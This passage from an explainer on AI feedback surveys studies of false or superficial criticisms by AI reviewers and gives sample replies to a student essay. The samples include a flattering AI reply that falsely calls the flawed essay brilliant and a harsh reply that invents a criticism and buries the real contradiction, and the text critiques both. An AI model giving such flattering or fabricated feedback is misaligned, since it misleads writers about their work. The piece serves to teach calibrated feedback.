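The rate also rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another AI decided whether each reply claimed a flaw. Its strictness can't explain the increase, because the same AI judged the replies with and without notes.

False alarms are less common when nobody has pushed the model to be critical. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran AI reviewers on 30 research papers with no planted errors. For most of the reviewers, under 10% of reported faults were clearly false, but three reviewers had rates between 11.5% and 22.7% on the machine learning papers.

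The kind of fault mattered more. Among the stronger systems, only 3% of general criticisms were false, but 30% of mathematical criticisms were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers. These rates are approximate because AI models and software checked the criticisms and left out those that were open to interpretation.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a study of student writing in a postgraduate data science course. A human assessor approved 90% of the points that GPT-4 raised and the instructor hadn't mentioned. If one comment in ten is wrong, a writer who receives 20 comments will get about two bad ones. Lists of that length are common. *GoodPoint* (2026) reports that human reviewers made about six comments on each research paper, while the four models it compared made between 11 and 21.

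Even accurate comments can bury the main fault. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared essay comments by six models with those by 61 experienced American teachers. About 48% of the teachers' comments asked for a mechanical correction, such as fixing a spelling mistake, versus 73% of the models'. One graduate student in Zhu and colleagues' study found AI comments "more numerous" than classmates' but often superficial.

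Asking a model to check its claims may work better than asking it to be harsh. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that a one-sentence instruction to verify roughly doubled the number of planted errors that two models found in papers. Finding more real errors doesn't guarantee reporting fewer false ones, so the AI should also quote the passage behind each fault and drop any fault that the passage doesn't support.

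Once a piece meets the required standard, the AI should say so, stop pressing for changes, and mark any remaining suggestions as optional, as code reviewers do. In the story experiment, the models' suggestions were less useful on the undamaged stories, where there was often less to fix.

### Four replies to the bus essay

Two weeks before the newspaper's deadline, a flattering AI might write:

> What a brilliant, nuanced essay! You have a real gift for this. I love the image of thousands of drivers switching to the bus. There are a few tiny typos, but the newspaper would be lucky to have it!

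The verdict is false, and the AI praises half of the contradiction without noticing the other half.

A needlessly harsh AI might write:

> This is nowhere near publishable. You never make clear what you are proposing. "Recieve" and "goverment" are misspelt in the first paragraph, and there is a comma splice in the third. Your tone is naive. Paragraphs 2 and 5 give conflicting passenger numbers. The last sentence is weak. The piece needs to be rewritten from scratch.

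This AI is right that the essay isn't ready, but it invented its first criticism, since the opening states the proposal clearly. It mentions the contradiction only after three small errors and a remark about tone. Its advice to "start again" would also make the writer throw away a sound idea.

The table shows, sentence by sentence, a calibrated reply to an essay two weeks before the deadline and how the reply changes if the writer shares the same essay one hour before.

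| Two weeks before | One hour before | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| This isn't ready for the newspaper yet. | The same | No |
| The main problem is that paragraph 2 says thousands of drivers will switch to the bus, but paragraph 5 says passenger numbers will hardly change. | The same | No |
| There are also about forty typing errors, and the editor wants clean copy. | The same | No |
| Keep the opening, which makes your proposal clear. | The same | No |
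| You have time to fix both problems. | The same | No |
| Find out what happened to passenger numbers in other cities with free buses, then rebuild the argument on the answer. | Cut the claim in paragraph 5 that the scheme will cost little because passenger numbers will hardly change. | Yes |
| Leave the typing errors until the argument is settled. | Then correct the typing errors and reread the whole essay. | Yes |
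| – | If it still makes sense, send it; if not, ask for more time or try the next issue. | Added |
| I'm confident about the contradiction, but I can't tell whether the editor will want the piece. | The same | No |

Only the advice changes. For a nervous writer, the AI could add a warmer first line, such as "I can see why you want to write about this", and leave the rest unchanged.
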